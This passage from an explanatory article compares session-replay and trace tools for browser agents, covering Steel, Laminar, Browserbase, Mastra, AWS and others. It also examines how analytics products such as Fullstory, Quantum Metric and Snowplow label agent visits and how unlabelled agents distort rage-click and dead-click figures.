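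Clicking a page or an action moves the recording to that moment. AWS also publishes a sample viewer that puts markers for clicks, form entries and page changes on the timeline. The service records DOM changes, so it may have some of rrweb's problems, even though AWS calls the main panel a video player.

The panel of protocol events is the biggest addition to what an ordinary replay product offers, because it can include commands that don't change the page. If the agent takes its screenshots through the protocol, the log may show when it took the last one before clicking. That would help explain the click on the wrong coloured square. Browserbase's player has a similar list.

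Steel, another cloud browser company, condenses the log. Steel's *Agent Traces* describes a list in which each row is one action, such as a click on "Sign in". Seventeen keystrokes become a single row. Each action has a coloured tick on the video's progress bar, and clicking a row moves the video to that frame.

Unlike the other tools, Steel shows a pause of more than ten seconds as a labelled divider in the list, such as "idle 23s", and keeps the video at full length. The threshold is the same as in early rrweb, so the number of dividers still depends on the agent's speed. The invented run of 40 steps at 15 seconds each would get a divider at almost every step, and the run with three-second steps would get none. But the dividers hide none of the recording, and they show how long each pause lasted.

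According to Steel's *Timeline and exports*, idle periods "help separate thinking from acting". This separation is rough because a pause may also include a slow page or a wait that the developer set. Steel's launch post compares watching the list live to watching an agent "think out loud", but the rows contain only actions and errors. The product's documentation, also called *Agent Traces*, presents this as a strength because the list is based on what happened in the browser, not on what the agent claimed.

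### Lining up the recording with the agent's trace

Some tools do show what the model was doing. Laminar's *Session replay for browser agents* describes a recording synchronized with the trace of model calls, tool calls and browser actions, so that moving through the recording also moves the trace. Browser Use, whose open-source agent works with Laminar, says the viewer can see the current step, the tool the agent is using, and that tool's input and output. For the agent that accepted the higher fare, a developer could go from the payment page to the model call just before the click.

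Microsoft's transcript view shows reasoning messages and a screenshot for each action. In *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation*, Microsoft promises customers that they can learn what happened, why and where.

Mastra, a toolkit for building agents, has a recording tool that lets the agent add captions such as "entering email address" to the video while it works (Scanlon, 2026, *Introducing Browser Recording for Mastra Agents*). Scanlon calls the captions "a running trace of its reasoning", though his examples describe actions without giving reasons. An agent that opens the wrong product, believing it is the right one, would probably caption it as the right one. The captions are therefore useful for finding where the agent's belief differs from what is on the page, but they are not independent evidence of what the agent did.

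Browserbase's marketing piece *See exactly what your agent did. Fix it before it matters* promises "the exact prompt your model was working with". The company's documentation describes a tab for sessions that use Stagehand, its own automation framework, and lists token usage, execution time, extraction schemas and results, but doesn't mention prompts or reasoning.

The table compares the tools' documented features. These include no frustration signals, such as rage clicks or dead clicks, and no score that ranks sessions by importance.

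| Tool | Type of recording | Idle time | Markers and linked lists | Model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browserbase | Video; new picture when the screen changes | No skipping documented | List of pages, protocol events and requests | Promised in marketing only |
| Cloudflare Browser Run | rrweb | Can be skipped in rrweb's player | None documented | Not documented |
| Browserless | rrweb | No skipping documented | Timeline of events, console messages and requests | Not documented |
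| Hyperbrowser | rrweb, optional video | Can be skipped in rrweb's player | None documented | Not documented |
| OpenHands | rrweb | Can be skipped in rrweb's player | None documented | Kept separately |
| Kernel | Video | No skipping documented | None documented | Separate logs |
| Upstash | Video | Recording stops after three minutes without screen activity | Tab switches | Not documented |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Screenshots | Left out between screenshots | List of actions | Yes, in the transcript |
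| AWS AgentCore | DOM changes and logs | No skipping documented | Linked pages and actions; timeline markers in a sample viewer | Not documented |
| Steel | Video and action log | Labelled if over ten seconds | Coloured ticks and linked actions | Left out deliberately |
| Laminar | Recording and trace | No skipping documented | Linked model calls, tool calls and actions | Model calls |
| Mastra | Video | No skipping documented | Captions by the agent | Only what the agent writes in captions |

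Dropping the rage click makes sense because most versions of the rule depend on clicking speed, but dropping the dead click is harder to justify. A tool that records both actions and DOM changes already has most of what it needs to detect dead clicks. Without these markers, if an agent clicks a broken button ten times, a developer who opens the run will usually see ten ordinary clicks and have to spot the pattern unaided.

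### How analytics products label agent visits

Website owners have none of these tools, and their analytics products first have to work out that a visitor was not a person.

Analytics tools used to be able to mistake an agent for a human visitor. Seer Interactive's *The New Analytics Blind Spot* describes a test in which the marketing agency sent OpenAI's early agent, Operator, to the agency's website. Google Analytics recorded the visit as someone arriving from a Bing search.

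Fullstory now has an AI Agent filter, which it lists under Suspicious Activity alongside signs of stolen passwords and database attacks. According to Fullstory's *Suspicious Activity Overview*, the filter checks a visitor's IP address and user-agent string (the text a browser or bot uses to identify itself) against a registry of known bots. The named agents include Manus, Amazon's Nova Act and Google's Mariner. A separate signal, AI Vendor, marks visits from the published IP addresses of companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, unless the site has told Fullstory to discard IP addresses.

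A registry works for agents that identify themselves or run on a known company's servers. But as Snowplow's *Agentic Browsing Is Here. Is Your Analytics Stack Ready?* explains, agents like Perplexity's Comet run in the customer's own browser. They send the same user-agent string as the customer and use the same login, so the registry has nothing to match. (Snowplow sells software for collecting behavioural data, including a product for detecting agents.)

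Other Fullstory signals might catch these agents by their behaviour. "No Pointer Movement" marks page visits of at least five seconds with clicks or typing but no mouse movement. "No Pointer Curve" marks visits in which the pointer moves only in straight jumps, which closely matches how the agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment moved it. Both signals can also flag people who navigate by keyboard. Fullstory doesn't promise to identify everything and recommends combining signals.

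Quantum Metric, another analytics company, relies mainly on behaviour. Smith (2025), in *Decoding AI traffic*, wrote that the company's AI Detection feature used "dozens of data points", including interaction speed, scrolling and the site the visitor came from, to separate people, crawlers, scrapers and agents. He describes browsing agents as unnaturally fast. Their individual clicks and keystrokes are fast, but their sessions often aren't short, so a rule that looks for short sessions would miss many of them.

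Quantum Metric's current product page, *AI Agent Visibility*, promises a score that classifies each session's visitor as human, uncertain or agent. It also promises to show "exactly where likely agents stall, repeat actions, hit errors, or abandon a transaction", and to trace failures to causes such as a button without a label. This is the closest any of these vendors comes to a frustration signal for agents, and repeated actions are a sensible thing to look for. But the page is an advertisement and gives no rules, thresholds or accuracy figures. A stall would also be hard to define, because a 30-second pause may only mean that the model is slow.

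AI Traffic Analytics, part of Quantum Metric's July 2026 release, separates automated visitors from people who clicked a link in ChatGPT or another chatbot. Both might appear in a report as "AI traffic", but the people produce ordinary human recordings.

Agents could also identify themselves reliably by signing their requests. Snowplow reports that ChatGPT's agent adds a cryptographic signature that a site can check against OpenAI's public key. The scheme, Web Bot Auth, became a working-group draft at the internet's main standards body in September 2026. Most sites don't check for signatures yet, and Fullstory's documentation does not list them among its signals.

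### What unlabelled agents do to the numbers

When announcing its new signals, Fullstory cited Cloudflare's estimate that 57% of web traffic is non-human. Bots probably account for a much smaller share of recordings, because many only download a page's text and never run the recorder's script. The agents that do run it can still distort a site's frustration figures in either direction.

Suppose a shop has 10,000 sessions a month from people and 2,500 from agents, and the two groups get stuck on dead buttons equally often. A stuck person clicks once and moves on, while a stuck agent clicks ten times, too slowly to count as a rage click.

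| | People | Agents | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| Sessions with a rage click | 500 (5%) | 25 (1%) | 525 (4.2%) |
| Sessions with a dead click | 400 (4%) | 100 (4%) | 500 (4%) |
| Total dead clicks | 400 | 1,000 | 1,400 |

If the shop had no agent visits at the start of the year, its rage click rate has fallen from 5% to 4.2% and its dead clicks have more than tripled, even though its human customers' experience has not changed. Of the three measures, only the share of sessions with a dead click, which counts each stuck visitor once, has stayed the same.

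A frustration score that adds up dead clicks would rank the 100 stuck agents above all 400 stuck people, so a shop that sorts by it might spend its time watching agents without knowing it. An activity score that counts pointer movement would tend to rank the agents lower, and a shop that sorts by that score might never see one.

Fullstory has a partial remedy for sudden increases. Its *StoryAI Opportunities* describes a feature that checks rage clicks, dead clicks, error clicks and several other measures every hour and reports unusual spikes. If most sessions behind a spike have at least one bot signal, the feature tags the report "Bot". Fullstory says the tag comes from a fixed rule, not an AI's judgement.

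A majority rule can mislead when traffic is mixed. If 60 agents and 40 people get stuck on the same broken button, and Fullstory detects all the agents, the spike gets the tag. A team that hides tagged spikes will miss a fault that affected 40 customers. With 40 agents and 60 people, the spike gets no tag, and the agents inflate the count. Customers can hide tagged spikes but can't list them separately or set an alert for them, so the tag is designed for teams that want to ignore bots. It is little help to a team that wants to know where its customers' agents fail, although that team could still search for individual sessions with the AI Agent filter.

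### Visits that a person and an agent share

Labeling a whole session as human or agent fails when the session contains both. Snowplow gives the example of a customer who logs in, looks around their account and then asks the browser's agent to renew a subscription, all of which the analytics product records as one session. Snowplow's *Can a single website session contain both human and AI activity?* recommends looking for the point where the pace of input changes from a person's to a machine's.

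Snowplow describes that point inconsistently. Its article first says that agents in a customer's browser produce mouse movements and clicks, in straight lines and at even intervals, and later says that they produce no mouse movement or scrolling. Snowplow's *Demo* uses the second description. In it, a website detects a handover from a person to an agent, shortens its articles to summaries, and starts an assistant when the person returns. A rule that treats a still mouse as a handover would detect some handovers, but it could also be triggered by a person who has stopped to read. Wang and colleagues' measurements fit the first description better, since their agents moved the pointer whenever they clicked.

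Snowplow's *Agentic Browsing Breaks Sessions* warns that when a customer and an agent share a visit, engagement figures collapse while purchases still go through. Shared visits also make a replay hard to interpret, because the viewer can't tell whether the customer or the agent paused.

The recording will probably not show the customer handing over to the agent. Customers usually type their instructions into a panel that belongs to the browser, outside the page, where the site's recorder can't log anything. If a customer took 20 seconds to type "find a cheaper plan and switch me to it", the early rrweb rule would classify those 20 seconds as idle and play them in five. To the viewer, it would then look as if the same customer had suddenly started moving very confidently.

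Fullstory's pointer signals may also miss the handover from customer to agent. "No Pointer Movement" marks only page visits without any mouse movement, so it won't mark a page where the customer moved the mouse before handing over. It could mark the next page if the agent works there alone. None of the replay products covered here has a documented marker for the moment of handover.

Control can also pass from an agent to a person. AWS lets a developer watch a live session, take over the browser and give it back. Kernel suggests stopping the recording before a person does anything sensitive and starting a new one afterwards. Browserless keeps recording but masks all text fields while a person has control. These precautions protect passwords, but they can hide the correction a person made when the agent went wrong.
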